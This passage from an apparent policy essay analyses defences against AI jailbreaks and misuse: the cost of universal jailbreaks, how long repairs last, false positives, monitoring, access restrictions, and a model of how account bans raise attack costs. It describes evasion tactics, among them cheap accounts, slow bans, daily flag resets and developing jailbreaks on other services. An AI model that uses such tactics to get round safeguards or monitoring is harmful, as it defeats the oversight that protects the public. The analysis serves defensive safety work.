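So there are requests that a model can reasonably refuse to everyone. The researchers selected and revised the 180 for this property, so the set can't show what share of an attacker's questions would have it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of what a bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology.

Models now often have more context than they did in 2024, such as a user's files and earlier conversations. This weakens the second premise only if the context is hard to fake. The hackers in the Cisco Talos logs supplied plenty of context, much of it false. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes getting the missing information from checks on the user, such as proof of where they work. A classifier would sort the model's answer into a risk category, and the system would check whether the user has the verification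 that category requires. This gives the decision to a system with better information, since a model can't judge purpose from the text.

### Signs that repairs are no longer enough

A developer can find out whether hardening works by attacking each new version of a model with the same tools. The developer should record the price of a universal jailbreak each time and compare it with what the safeguards cost to build and run. If breaks get cheaper while defence gets more expensive, the developer is in the same position as websites were between 2007 and 2010, when wages for CAPTCHA solvers fell by more than 90% and harder puzzles mostly slowed visitors down.

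At Anthropic and OpenAI, the trend up to mid-2026 was in the other direction. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. They attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Anthropic's classifiers also became much cheaper to run. To see a trend, a developer needs to measure the price with the same attack tools each time, but it should also record the price with the best attack available, since a capable attacker will pay that.

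The lifetime of a repair matters in relation to the time needed to make one. If a developer takes *r* days to deploy a fix, and attackers then need *L* days to find the next break, they have a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

*r* / (*r* + *L*).

For a developer that takes one day, this is 3% if each fix lasts a month and 50% if it lasts a day. Antivirus signatures were at the bad end of this range by 2014, when crypting services replaced malware as soon as scanners detected it. For an AI model, *L* is hard to measure because it ends when the first attacker succeeds, and the developer may not hear about it for weeks. The developer can estimate *L* by paying testers to attack the model regularly, but the estimate will be too long if real attackers are more skilled.

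Rising false positives are another sign, but an average over all traffic can hide them. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a toxicologist, and an update starts blocking a fifth of toxicologists' requests. The overall refusal rate rises by 0.002 percentage points, which nobody would notice. A developer should keep a collection of real, harmless requests from the fields closest to the forbidden material and run every new version on it. Chellapilla and colleagues did the equivalent for CAPTCHAs in 2005, when they tested both people and programs and found that, as distortion increased, people failed first. A similar result for a classifier would mean that tightening it further would mainly turn away legitimate customers.

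The most worrying attacks are general methods that still work after a fix. To detect one, the developer can rerun the whole attack after each repair and measure how much more it costs. Retesting the old prompt isn't enough, because a prompt the developer has already seen is easy to block. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks for this reason, expecting that the exact wording would no longer work but the underlying trick would. For text CAPTCHAs, the turning point came in 2014, with a program that didn't need new code for each puzzle. AISI's February 2026 attack on classifiers looks similar, since it searches for new jailbreaks automatically and still worked in May. But a general defence can sometimes withstand a general attack. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination in the FAR.AI sample, so their developers can't have been blocking known prompts one by one.

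The developer should decide in advance what result would make it change course. Over two decades, CAPTCHA researchers raised the pass rate at which they considered a puzzle broken from 0.01% to 40%, and a company with a product to release would be under more pressure to move its limit. To set a limit, Clymer and colleagues suggest that testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and that the developer put the estimate into a model of how much the system would add to the risk of serious harm. A drop in that effort then matters if it makes jailbreaks feasible for many more people who would use them.

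### Monitoring accounts or restricting access

If a filter needs support, the developer's next choice depends partly on whether it can see attackers' failed attempts. An attack that produces hundreds of flags gives a company something to investigate. Even one blocked request was enough to lead Anthropic to the biology platform. Makers of malware, by contrast, can keep their failed attempts on their own computers, where defenders can't see them. A developer can measure how much seeing failed attempts helps by having testers attack from ordinary accounts that staff don't know about, and counting the harmful answers they get before anyone closes the accounts. In most published tests, attackers had nothing to fear from a ban, so these tests measure only the filter.

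Monitoring is less useful when the wording of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, because even an investigator who reads the whole conversation may not be able to tell a criminal from a security tester. Expert ratings like those in the FAR.AI study can test for this. If experts who see only the text disagree about its purpose, or can reword the request to sound innocent without changing its substance, a better classifier won't solve the problem. The request to GPT-5.6 Sol for a program that decrypts Chrome's cookies would fail this test, and OpenAI now lets the model answer it only for approved users.

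Access restrictions should also come first when a single success can do irreversible harm, especially if an attacker can do the damage faster than the company can notice and respond. In the espionage campaign, Claude needed hours to copy a database, while Anthropic's investigation took ten days. If a company catches each attacker after three successes, the harm is trivial when each success is a spam account but possibly disastrous when each is a working weapon design. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect restrictions on some abilities to become increasingly necessary as AI systems improve.

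Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and it rules out both monitoring and access checks. A developer has to decide whether it will need either before publishing. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in current regulation.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, helps check what each alternative can provide. It divides current practice into five measures. Two change the model itself, by filtering its training data or training it further afterwards. Two more, monitoring and access control, apply once people are using the model. The fifth, testing before release, helps a company decide on the conditions of release and design the other safeguards.

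The earlier cases suggest that monitoring can end a campaign but can't take back an answer the model has already given, and that access control keeps out strangers but does little against stolen accounts. Only the two measures that change the model still apply after someone downloads it. Anyone can easily remove trained refusals, so for open-weight models that leaves filtering the training data. Testing doesn't stop attackers directly, but developers need it to know which of the other measures to use.

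Nobody can yet say reliably how often these measures work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and says developers differ widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same complaint about monitoring two years earlier. The leading companies combine the measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents blocking and monitoring as layers of one defence.

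### What bans can add to the cost of an attack

Take the earlier example based on AISI's February 2026 search, in which the company flags half of the 660,000 queries and closes each account at its tenth flag, so that the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. If a new account costs $5, they cost $165,000 in total. In general, bans add

*Q* × *f* × *a* ÷ *k*

to the cost of an attack, where *Q* is the number of queries, *f* the share that the company flags, *a* the price of an account and *k* the number of flags that leads to a ban.

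The number of queries comes from the real attack, but the other three numbers are assumptions, and the price of an account matters a great deal. The assumed $5 is close to the $4.93 that sellers charged to get a fake account through a text-message check in Japan, but the American price was only $0.26. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' plan has up to $30,000, so bans would make this search too expensive only if an account cost about 90 cents or more.

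| Change to the example | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | $165,000 |
| Accounts cost $0.26 | 33,000 | $8,580 |
| Attacker chooses queries so that only 5% are flagged | At least 11,500 | At least $58,000 |
| Bans take effect an hour late | About 180 | About $900 |
| The count of flags starts again every day | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| Attacker develops the jailbreak on another service | 0 | $0 |

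An attacker can reduce the number of flags by sending less suspicious queries, but will learn less from each one. The attacker learns from whether the filter blocks a query, and a result that is easy to predict teaches very little. Information theory measures this as

*H*(*f*) = −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*).

The value is 1 when the filter blocks half the queries and 0.29 when it blocks 5%, so as a rough guide, the cautious attacker needs at least 3.5 times as many queries. Bans still add about $58,000 to the cost, so this caution saves the attacker less than one might expect.

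Slow enforcement helps the attacker far more. If each account sends one query a second and the ban comes an hour after the tenth flag, an account lasts about 3,600 queries instead of 20. The company could avoid this by suspending accounts automatically while staff review them, but that would also suspend innocent people.

For the same reason, the company can't keep adding up an account's flags forever. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary customer who sends 100 queries a day would get a tenth flag after about 200 days. If the company restarts the count each morning, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can collect nine flags on each of them every day and finish the search in 37 days without losing an account. With a weekly count, the search would take 37 weeks, and ordinary customers would almost never reach ten flags in a week. But a security tester who sends 100 queries a day and gets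 false flags on 5% of them would reach ten in two days, so the company would have to review such accounts by hand or approve them in advance.

Bans don't help if the attacker can search for jailbreaks elsewhere. An attacker might develop a jailbreak on a service that doesn't ban anyone, then use it on the better-protected model. In AISI's contest with Gray Swan, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, though nobody has shown that this holds for jailbreaks aimed at a particular company's classifiers. A seller could also split the cost of a search among customers. With 1,000 customers, even the $165,000 search would cost each of them $165, if the developer didn't block the jailbreak first.
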